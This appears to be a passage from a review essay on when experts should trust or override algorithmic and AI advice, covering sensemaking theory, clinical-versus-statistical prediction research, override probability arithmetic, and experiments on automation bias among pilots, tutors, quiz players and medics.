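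The real events in Kosovo show how reasonable this can seem to the people involved. The planners assumed that college students make their own decisions. They first thought the problem was the bus drivers, then the Danes, who had donated the bus and did not want armed guards on it, and then whether the students felt safe. They showed the students videos of the aerial surveillance that would protect them, but they needed to convince the students' mothers. Even their cultural adviser, a Serb born in Montenegro, did not anticipate this.

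It isn't clear that experience prevents fixation. Sieck and colleagues describe their own evidence as "quite mixed", because experienced people questioned anomalies more but also tended to be more confident in ambiguous situations. They also cite Kevin Dunbar's research on biologists at work. Experienced scientists were more willing than others to give up a hypothesis, but some of the most experienced went too far and threw out good data that supported their hypotheses.

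Preserving a frame can lead a person to reject machine advice rightly or wrongly. Suppose that 18 of every 20 sepsis alerts about surgical patients on the nurse's ward are false. A nurse who dismisses all 20 because surgery raises the pulse will be right 18 times and miss two infections. The nurse uses the same argument to preserve a correct frame in the 18 cases and a wrong one in the other two, where dismissing the alert is under-reliance. The theory suggests that the nurse can do better by working out what the frame predicts, for example that the pulse will slow within an hour of the painkiller, and checking whether it happens.

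Fixation can also cause over-reliance if the machine supplies the frame. A nurse who reads the alert before seeing the patient may start from sepsis and treat the shaking hand as shivering. The 2007 chapter cites a study of intelligence analysts in which misleading first articles often distorted the rest of the analysis by shaping what the analysts searched for next. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) argues that AI could affect groups similarly by offering a conclusion while people's own understanding is still vague. The paper presents this as a question for research and does not test it.

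### Making sense of the patient and the system

When an alert contradicts a nurse's judgement, the nurse may have misunderstood the patient or the system. To work out which, the nurse has to make sense of both at once. In the invented case, a fast pulse and rapid breathing raise the risk score whatever their cause. A nurse who did not know this might assume that the system had found some sign of infection in the laboratory results, and keep looking for it. A nurse who understood the score but had never seen alcohol withdrawal might conclude that the alert was a false alarm and stop investigating.

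This double task is harder if the system gives only its conclusion. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that when AI interprets information as well as retrieving it, users may no longer see how it selected and weighed the evidence or what it left out. An expert can then compare the system's conclusion with their own, but cannot find the step where their reasoning diverged from the system's.

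### Six obstacles that technology puts before expertise

NDM researchers worried about this long before current AI. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) warned the US Air Force that systems meant to give commanders an information advantage might make skilled people perform worse. He proposed six obstacles as hypotheses. The last column of the table covers whether each still applies to a system that gives a conclusion without the cues behind it.

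| Obstacle | How it could get in an expert's way | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive data | People use irrelevant data along with the relevant | Much less, unless there are too many alerts |
| Pre-processed data | Experts cannot build their own picture from the details | Yes, in its strongest form |
| Excessive procedures | Fixed routines stop experts adapting to the case | Only where the employer prescribes a response to each alert |
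| Formal analyses | Spelling out every factor can disturb a subtle judgement | Rarely, as software can now read records directly |
| Passive data handling | People receive information and stop looking for it | Yes |
| Interfaces that obscure the big picture | Patterns and changes are hard to see | Yes, if a score hides what is changing and how fast |

Klein had good evidence for some of these obstacles. One study found that expert meteorologists agreed less about where dangerous downdraughts would form as they received more and better information. In several experiments, people made worse judgements about complex tasks when they first had to analyse the tasks formally. But those findings concern excessive data and formal analyses, the two obstacles that a system of this kind largely removes.

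The evidence on pre-processed data was weaker. Some weapons directors on AWACS radar aircraft had earlier worked as ground controllers, marking targets on the screen with grease pencils. They told researchers they had a better feel for the situation then than after computers began tagging the aircraft for them. Klein also describes highly skilled weather forecasters who sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's plots were too coarse to show local features. These accounts make it plausible that experts lose something when a machine does the first stage of their work, but neither measures the effect on their decisions.

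People may handle data less passively when an AI system can answer follow-up questions. The nurse could ask which readings had raised the score and whether anything else might explain them. This would restore some of the active search that Klein thought experts needed, but the AI would then be the source of both the conclusion and the evidence for it, so looking at the patient is still a better check.

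Klein asked whether technology interferes with expertise, not whether it makes results worse. If a system is more accurate than a nurse, patients may do better on average even though the nurse's own judgement suffers. The loss of judgement would show mainly when the system is wrong and someone needs to notice.

### Whether the theory can be refuted

The main objection to the data/frame theory is that it can describe almost any course of thought. A nurse who sticks with the first explanation is preserving the frame, one who doubts it is questioning the frame, and one who drops it is reframing. Because these activities can come in any order and people can skip some of them, it is hard to imagine a record of someone's thinking that would contradict the theory.

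Pontis and Blandford (2015), in *Understanding "Influence"*, tried to test the data/frame theory by asking 11 researchers at University College London to identify leading figures and rising stars in their own field and in chemistry. In all 44 tasks, people worked with a single frame. When the researchers' activities were coded in detail for 16 of the tasks, some expected ones were missing, such as tracking anomalies or seeking a new frame, and two appeared that the theory did not include. Pontis and Blandford proposed extending the theory to cover tasks of this kind. This is reasonable because the theory was developed for unfolding events, but it means that the missing activities did not count against the theory.

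In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber find the theory useful but argue that it uses "frame" for both general knowledge and beliefs about a particular case. Knowing what alcohol withdrawal looks like is different from believing that this patient has it. A nurse who fails to reframe may lack the general knowledge, or may have it but not think of it, and the two failures need different remedies. They add that the theory seems to imply that people use one frame at a time, although people often combine several. A nurse who has to understand both a patient and a risk score is an example.

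Klein and colleagues maintain that the theory offers "nonobvious, testable hypotheses", and some of its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. According to Commoncog, the 2007 chapter holds that experts perform worse when they keep more than two or three frames in mind. It also holds that experts who commit to a frame early and watch for violated expectations do better than people who try to keep an open mind. This second claim contradicts a lot of ordinary advice, and the Army's data fit it poorly. In the governor scenario, 59% of people with field experience said that they should suspend judgement until they knew more, compared with 30% of the public. This is weak evidence against the claim because the two coders agreed on only 56% of their ratings of this point, and people who say they are suspending judgement may already have a favourite explanation.

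A better test would plant false information in a case, such as another patient's blood result, and measure how long clinicians take to notice. The theory predicts that they will recover more slowly the earlier the false result appears, and that experts will recover faster than novices. Researchers could also ask half the clinicians to name a working diagnosis immediately and say what they expect to see next, and ask the other half to wait. If those who waited caught the error sooner, that would be evidence against the claim about early commitment.

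The same design could test the theory's predictions about machine advice, with AI alerts in place of the blood result. Some alerts would need to be correct and others false, and some would need to arrive before the clinician saw the patient. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as explaining an alert away, or they could fit the theory to any result. Trials of explanation methods based on the theory are a less direct test, because a method can help people even if the theory behind it is partly wrong.

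## When expert judgement can be trusted against an algorithm

A nurse who explains away a sepsis alert is trusting their own judgement of the patient over the system's output. Psychologists have long disagreed about how reliable such judgements are. NDM researchers tend to admire experts, having studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements often work. Researchers in a rival tradition, heuristics and biases, study the errors that intuition produces and expect simple formulas to do better than experts.

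Daniel Kahneman, who helped to found the rival tradition, learned to distrust his own judgement as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Kahneman and Klein recount that results from the training school showed these assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this misplaced confidence the illusion of validity.

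### Formulas against clinicians

Kahneman made sense of this experience by reading a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception later turned out to contain a statistical error, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts it as a tie.

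In one of these studies, an early test of machine advice, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. The formula used only each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test, while the counsellors also had further test results and an interview of about an hour. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three beat it by too little to rule out chance. Seeing the formula's prediction before making their own improved the counsellors' accuracy, but they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was borderline. Weak counsellors who could consult the formula did as well as the good ones.

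Meehl was cautious about the early evidence because nearly all the studies concerned predictions of only success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and few described how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and Meehl later reported on a broader set of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula did better in 64 of them, the clinicians did better in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula.

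In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that formulas beat expert judgement almost by definition when predictions are scored by their average success. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. Predicting recovery for everyone gives 70 right answers. A clinician who predicts recovery for 70 of them, but can't tell which 70, will get about 58 right. To do better than 70, the clinician needs information that the records leave out. But this argument applies to the best possible formula for the recorded data, and a real formula may fall well short of that if the patient population has changed since it was built.

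### Goldberg's models of judges

Clinicians might do worse than a formula because they weight the evidence wrongly, or because they apply good weights inconsistently. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found a way to separate the two. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced their judgements. These models used no information about the patients' true diagnoses, so they could only imitate the psychologists.

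Even so, 25 of the 29 models (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. Goldberg's explanation is that people who are tired, bored or distracted judge the same case differently on different days, while a model always gives the same answer. The model's advantage, $\Delta$, is

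$$\Delta = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The first term is the accuracy the model gains by being consistent. It depends on how closely the psychologist's weights match the best ones ($G$), how well the scores predict the diagnosis ($R_e$) and how consistently the psychologist applies their own weights ($R_s$). The second term is the accuracy the model loses by ignoring any real insight that a weighted sum cannot express ($C$). For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.072 and the loss about 0.046. So the psychologists knew something that their models missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this knowledge raised it.

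Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average did no better (0.33). This supports Goldberg's explanation, since averaging had already cancelled out most of the random variation. But a formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44, and replacing a typical psychologist with a model closed only about a fifth of the gap between the psychologist and that formula. Most of the remaining gap came from psychologists giving the scores the wrong weights.

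Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies comparing people with models that imitate their judgements. They confirmed that the models tend to beat the people they imitate, and found no clear evidence that it mattered whether those people were experts or novices. However, they left out studies in which people received feedback on their judgements, so the finding may not apply to work where people regularly learn whether they were right.

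### When intuition becomes skill

Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, but in a joint 2009 paper in *American Psychologist* both accepted that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the person has learned. Skilled intuition therefore requires work with high enough environment validity, meaning that the available cues reliably indicate what is true or what will happen. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

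A building about to collapse probably gives some early sign that a commander can learn to notice. A public sign that a share is about to rise is unlikely to exist, because buyers acting on it would already have pushed up the price. High validity does not require certainty, since poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they will lose many of them.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient without washing. This spread the disease, which then seemed to confirm the doctor's hunches.

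Feeling confident does not show that either condition holds. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence seems to fit together, so several weak clues that repeat one another can make a person very sure. A nurse's certainty alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule a risk score, and the nurse's record with similar patients would be a better one.

That record may also vary from task to task. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experts performed well and occupations in which they performed badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professions have it.

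Kahneman and Klein differ somewhat on whether experts know the limits of their skill. Klein points to weather forecasters and engineers, who usually refuse to judge matters outside their field. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that experts don't know exactly where those limits are. They may disagree because they have studied different jobs. An engineer soon hears about a mistake, whereas a financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term forecasts but very little on long-term ones, and may carry confidence in the short-term forecasts over to the long-term ones.

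### What they concluded about algorithms

Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do much better than people in two opposite situations. When validity is low, as in deciding who should get a loan, a formula can detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. When validity is very high, almost perfect performance is possible but people's attention lapses, which is why automatic trains suit airports. Between these extremes, they argue, experienced people with good feedback will find any strong, simple cue. They knew of no study in Meehl's tradition that had shown clinicians missing one.

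This reasoning suited formulas with a few variables. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, and a system trained on scans or notes may learn many of the strong cues that an expert took years to learn. High environmental validity still allows a nurse to become skilled, but it no longer implies that the nurse will outperform the machine.

NDM researchers also set strict conditions for using an algorithm. Its builders need the right list of variables, an outcome they can measure, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and circumstances that are unlikely to change. Kahneman and Klein agree that people should supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, by monitoring its performance and watching for changes in the conditions it is used in. They also warn that automation bias makes this supervision hard to sustain. Such supervision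 concerns an algorithm's record over many cases, whereas a nurse at the bedside has to decide whether to overrule it in a single case.

### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that the expert is right with probability $e$ and the AI with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. They can disagree in only two ways. Either the expert is right and the AI wrong, with probability $e(1-a)$, or the AI is right and the expert wrong, with probability $a(1-e)$. When they disagree, the chance that the expert is right is therefore

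$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a)+a(1-e)}.$$

If an expert is right 80% of the time ($e = 0.8$) and an AI is right 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$), the chance that the expert is right when they disagree is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. An expert who overrode the AI at every disagreement would be wrong in more than two-thirds of those cases. For a kind of case that the AI handles badly, with $e = 0.95$ and $a = 0.6$, the chance is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93, so the expert should nearly always override. The chance is above one half whenever $e$ is larger than $a$, so the decision to override should depend on which of the two is more accurate on cases like the present one.

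Experts and AI systems often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same records or because the AI learned from experts' past judgements. The table shows the effect for 100 cases with $e = 0.8$ and $a = 0.9$.

| Cases that both get wrong | Only the expert is right | Only the AI is right | Chance the expert is right when they disagree | Chance both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
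| 0 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 31% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 11% |

The more errors the expert and the algorithm share, the less often the weaker of the two is right when they disagree, and the weaker the evidence that they are right when they agree. Even with no shared errors, this expert is right in only a third of disagreements. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman advises keeping judgements independent. When people guess how many coins are in a jar, the average becomes more accurate as more people guess, but not if they hear one another's guesses first. For the same reason, a nurse's agreement with a score means more if the nurse judged the patient before seeing the score.

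The formula also averages over disagreements in both directions, which can mislead when the condition is rare. Suppose that one patient in ten is deteriorating, and that the nurse ($e = 0.8$) and the score ($a = 0.9$) are each as accurate with sick patients as with stable ones. A nurse who worries despite a low score will be right only about 5% of the time, while a nurse who dismisses a high score will be right 80% of the time. It may still be sensible to act on the worry and not on the dismissal, which means calling the doctor each time. If missing a deterioration does as much harm as 50 needless calls, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of deterioration is above 2%, which it is in both cases.

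### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a professor has an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for the injury. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a fair number of cases.

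Grove and Meehl reply that people too often see "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding the formula. If clinicians were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, since the two score the same wherever they agree. The studies show that they aren't more accurate, so most of these departures must be mistakes. Clinicians may not notice this because they remember the errors they prevented and forget the ones they introduced.

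The cast is also an unusually good reason because anyone can see it and it almost certainly rules out the cinema. A nurse who finds that the pulse sensor has slipped off a patient's finger has a similarly good reason to ignore the score. A feeling that the patient "isn't the type" to develop sepsis is much weaker, because the nurse could be wrong both about the patient and about how the supposed trait affects the risk of sepsis.

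But the arithmetic does not show that people should never override a formula. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements come from the inconsistency and poor weighting that Goldberg measured, rather than from special facts. These could mask a smaller number of good overrides in the overall results. Imagine 100 disagreements, 20 of them over an apparent broken leg. The expert is right in 16 of those 20 and in only 20 of the other 80. Always overriding gives 36 right answers and never overriding gives 64, but overriding only for the broken legs gives 76. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether broken-leg overrides improve accuracy. Most of the comparisons they reviewed could not have tested this, because the clinicians made their predictions without seeing the formula's answer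 and so were not deciding whether to overrule it.

### What changes as the AI improves

Against an AI that is right 99% of the time, an expert who is right 80% of the time would be right in only about 4% of their disagreements. Overriding the AI is then worthwhile only in the few kinds of case where it is still weak, or when the expert has facts that it lacks. Better access to data makes the latter rarer too. If the system can process notes saying that the professor is in a cast, the researcher no longer has any information that the system lacks.

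Suppose again that the AI is right in 90% of all cases and the expert in 80%, but that in one kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the total, the expert is right 95% of the time and the AI only 60%. An expert who overrides the AI in exactly those cases and follows it in the rest will be right in 93.5% of all cases. So an expert who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it by knowing where it is weak.

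Experts need to recognise hard cases more precisely when those cases are rare. An expert might recognise nine in ten of the hard cases but also mistake one in ten of the ordinary cases for hard ones. Overriding the AI on this basis is worthwhile if, in 100 cases, it gains about 3.2 right answers and loses about 1.4. If a better system left only one hard case in 100, and the gap between the AI and the expert on ordinary cases stayed the same, the same expert would gain 0.3 right answers and lose 1.5, and would do better to follow the AI every time.

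Judging where an AI is weak also requires valid cues and feedback, and a good nurse will not necessarily be able to do it. The feedback is likely to be poor. If a score is wrong for one patient in 100, a nurse who sees 20 patients a shift will see one wrong score every five shifts on average, and may never learn that it was wrong.

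## Experiments on expertise and advice outside medicine

Some of the earliest experiments on expertise and machine advice were in aviation and tested what happens when a computer misleads an experienced pilot.

### Wrong advice in the cockpit

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning computer, assigned at random. With the first, the pilot sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second could also search for the shortest route within limits the pilot set, such as no more than light turbulence. The third ran such a search by itself and displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

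Each pilot worked through four cases in about an hour and a half. In the third, the computer suggested a poor route because its program treated weather forecasts as certain. Pilots know that storms don't always move as forecast, so they knew enough to reject the suggestion. The researchers included this case to test whether an automatic suggestion would keep pilots from using that knowledge.

Two pilots' comments on the first case show how pilots can use that knowledge. One had only the sketching tool. While drawing a southern route, he reasoned that the storm "could move a little further south" than forecast, and shifted the route to allow for it. The other, using the second version, looked at the radar and decided to go north before he asked the computer for a route. He found its route "about what I would have in mind" and then checked it for turbulence. Both had formed a view of the weather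 before they saw any recommendation, which a pilot using the third version had less chance to do.

The version of the system strongly influenced how the pilots reasoned and how well they performed. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their hours flown, type of flying or familiarity with computers. But all 30 pilots were veterans, so the study could not show much about how veterans differ from beginners.

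Four years later, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of highly automated airliners in simulated flights. The pilots could make an omission error, by missing a problem because the automation did not report it, or a commission error, by acting on a false automated cue without checking it. They could check the automation against other cues, and rejecting a false cue was correct.

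The researchers also varied whether pilots would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and double-check the automation.

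The pilots were liable to "remember" cues that had not been there, which is the most awkward finding for interview research. When they described their decisions, they reported signs they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. An interviewer relying on such an account would conclude that the pilot had checked the warning against other evidence.

Beginners have similar trouble. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied on the flight instruments alone had a much higher response rate. Experience does not make people immune to misleading automation, but these studies can't show whether it makes them less vulnerable, because the students and the pilots did different tasks.

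### Sound advice that experts reject

Professionals also reject good advice, sometimes even when it matches their own earlier decisions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn showed air traffic controllers solutions to conflicts between aircraft that appeared to come from a machine. Some were replays of solutions that the same controller had chosen earlier. The controllers did not know this, and they rejected some of the replays.

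An unfamiliar way of thinking cannot explain why the controllers rejected that advice. They may have objected to its source, or they may have preferred something different on a different day, just as Goldberg's clinical psychologists judged personality tests inconsistently. Rejecting the advice was not necessarily a mistake, since there is often more than one safe way to keep two aircraft apart.

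Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so it is easier to measure how much accuracy people lose by rejecting advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, who compared lay people with national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice, and their accuracy suffered. They counted as experts because of their work, but world events offer few reliable cues and feedback on forecasts is slow, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions they may have had less skill than their jobs implied.

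The same doubt applies to a more recent experiment, whose full error rates are available. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise credits the student's effort on something specific, which "good job" does not do. Two senior tutors labelled the responses, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. All participants first took a short training module on effective praise.

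Participants judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four displays, all based on GPT-4, already an old model at the time of the study. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in 80% of them. The table uses the participants' error rates to show what would happen in 100 cases when the AI gave a verdict with no explanation.

| Errors in 100 cases | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors without AI | Non-tutors with AI |
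|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right (80 cases) | 20.1 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 10.7 |
| AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| All cases | 30.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.8 |

When the AI's verdict was on the screen, tutors over-relied on it less than non-tutors (66% against 76%) and under-relied on it more (21% against 13%). Their greater scepticism prevented about two errors per 100 cases but caused about six. Both groups made more errors than the AI alone, which would have made 20 per 100 cases.

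Chen and colleagues call the tutors experts, but without AI the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors. The experiment therefore shows people with relevant training resisting advice they had no special ability to judge, but not what happens when people with superior skill receive advice. If we apply the override formula to the tutors' unaided answers, a tutor who disagreed with the AI would have been right only about a third of the time.

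The groups also differed in age and recruitment. The tutors were 22 years old on average, while the non-tutors, whom the researchers recruited through a website for paid research participants, were 39. The non-tutors seem to have gained more from the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The evidence that the two groups relied on the AI differently is stronger than the evidence that it helped one more than the other.

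Whether the tutors' scepticism looks like a fault depends on how accurate the researchers made the AI. If each group had kept its own rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, the tutors would have done better than the other group with an AI that was right in fewer than about 57% of cases. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have done more than six percentage points worse.

### People who think themselves expert

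Job titles and training may matter partly because they make people confident. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* studied this confidence directly by classing people as experts if they rated their own financial skills in the top 30% of the sample, which made 115 of the 455 participants experts. Everyone made eight decisions on matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. They chose an answer, saw any advice and could then change their answer. They were under no particular time pressure and never learned whether they had been right.

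Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones, and the AI always recommended a good one. It gave half the participants advice on every decision. It told the rest at the start that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, but the researchers had chosen those two at random.

The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everybody received advice.

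| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Others | 73% | 68% |

Rejecting the advice was a mistake only when the first answer was bad, because someone who had already picked one good option lost nothing by refusing the other. After a bad first answer, experts whose AI always gave advice became less willing to switch as the experiment went on (from 57% to 41%). Experts whose AI sometimes gave none stayed about as willing as before (61%, then 67%). Their final answers were also right more often than other participants', although that analysis was exploratory.

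The paper attributes the effect to mental effort, on the grounds that confident people tire of weighing each recommendation against a judgement they already trust. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the paper estimates that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

One possible explanation is that the constant adviser was annoying. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended a good option without taking the participant's answer into account, so it sometimes urged people to switch from one good answer to another. The researchers checked for this and found that experts who had experienced more disagreement from the adviser were no less likely to accept advice later. With so few experts in the sample, I don't think this finding rules out the explanation.

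The effect of self-rated skill disappeared when the researchers instead measured skill by the accuracy of people's first answers. This fits an earlier controlled study at the US National Intelligence University (Hood, 2023), in which self-assessed experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. If confidence leads people to reject advice, a study that defines experts by self-rating will tend to find under-reliance whether or not those experts are skilled.

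### Experts who can learn when the machine is wrong

Quiz players offer a better test of real skill, because a long competitive record is hard to fake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The question writers had looked for subjects on which either people or AI tended to fail.

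On one type of question, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, higher than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AI teammates' answers.

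Unlike the tutors, these teams outperformed the AI. They had the advantage that people and AI had different strengths on the questions, and each team had two AI answers to compare. The players could also often tell a plausible answer from a silly one, even when they hadn't thought of it themselves. When the AIs disagreed and a right answer was available, teams that changed their answer usually relied on their own knowledge, and about 91% of those choices were right. Choices based on the AIs' confidence scores were right only about half the time.

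Gor and colleagues report error rates of only 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance. These figures are not comparable with those for the tutors. Gor and colleagues define under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer when an AI had offered the right one, so they do not count a team that switched to another AI's wrong answer. Teams also had no answer, or no confidence in their answer, about half the time, which makes help easier to accept.

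Confident teams kept a wrong answer in 16.9% of the cases where an AI had the right one, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Teams did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, staying wrong in 20 of 31 cases. The data/frame theory would lead us to expect this, since the agreeing AI gives teams a reason to explain away the other AI's answer.

It is less clear whether the best players were the best at using AI. The paper reports that high-skill players were better calibrated, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22% for low-skill players, but it also finds that a team's skill did not predict how well it used AI. Strong teams tended to under-rely on AI, weak teams tended to over-rely on it, and those in the middle struck the best balance. Players may be good at knowing when they are right without being good at knowing when an AI is. The study had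 only nine teams, so I would not put much weight on either result.

When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams became better at picking the right answer during the tournament, improving from 27% to 75%. Unlike the people making financial decisions, they could quickly see which agents answered correctly. Some of the gain may have come from weaker teams dropping out before the final rounds, or from teams choosing better agents. Still, the improvement suggests that skilled people can learn where a system is weak when they see its mistakes soon after using it.

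### Time pressure

The quiz also had a faster type of question, which any player or AI could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong one could lose the team five points and shut it out of the question. Nobody could check an AI's answer before it counted, so the team's only control was to mute the AI in advance. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

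Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and together they captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. But teams rarely got the timing right. In 73% of cases they muted an agent later than they should have, usually after it had lost them points. When they muted too early, they did so by almost ten questions on average, which suggests that a few bad answers could lead a team to mute an agent that would have been useful later.

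Deciding from a machine's record whether to trust it at all is a different skill from judging one piece of advice. People who have no time to check each recommendation have to make that decision beforehand. Waiting for better advice also takes time. An AI that interrupts a quiz question early has heard fewer clues, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, 2025) describes a similar trade-off between accuracy and time in emergency medicine.

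None of these experiments varied how much time people had for the same task, so they cannot show whether time pressure makes experts follow advice more or less. The tutors could take as long as they liked, but they spent only about six seconds on each case when the AI gave just a verdict. Chen and colleagues ask whether a busy teacher late at night would simply follow the AI. The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model suggests that a hurried expert would ignore a list of options, whereas research on automation bias suggests that the expert would accept the top one. A simple experiment could test these predictions by giving experts the same cases and the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and varying only the deadline.

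### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

Some urgent decisions cannot be scored this way. Military medics with too many casualties may disagree about whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first, or whether to favour someone from their own side. The US defence research agency DARPA (2022) described a plan to study trust in such cases. Triage professionals would compare decisions by a human, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm matched to human priorities, without knowing which was which. They would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

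Summerville and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, found that people were more willing to trust and delegate to a system whose decision-making attributes matched their own. Kitware, a company that built algorithms for the DARPA programme, also reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that matching raised trust and willingness to delegate. The programme's next goal is to raise the preference for matched systems over ordinary ones from 60% to 85%. If people were choosing between two options, 60% is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

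The people in these studies range widely in expertise. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study with 263 civilians, chosen because they had no medical or triage training. A British trial in October 2025 used military medics. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that the decisions came from an AI. Hiding the AI's role separates a medic's reaction to the decisions from any dislike of machines.

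No rejection here is right or wrong, so these medics can't be called over-reliant or under-reliant. A medic may have good reason to delegate questions of priority to someone who shares their values. But the same preference would be dangerous in a factual judgement, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally, because an adviser who thinks like the medic will probably make many of the same mistakes.

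### Domain expertise and experience with AI

Experience with AI may affect reliance differently from domain expertise. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the role of this experience in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task set in a national security context with help from a human or an AI. The participants were members of the public, so the study concerns knowledge of AI rather than expertise in security.

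People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A study that divided people only into "familiar" and "unfamiliar" could miss this pattern, or find opposite effects depending on where it set the cutoff.

Together with the other experiments, this suggests that sceptical experts and people who understand AI may reject advice for different reasons. The self-rated financial experts rejected more advice because they were confident in themselves, regardless of how accurate they were. Someone who understands AI might reject a particular answer because they recognise the type of question as one that such systems get wrong.

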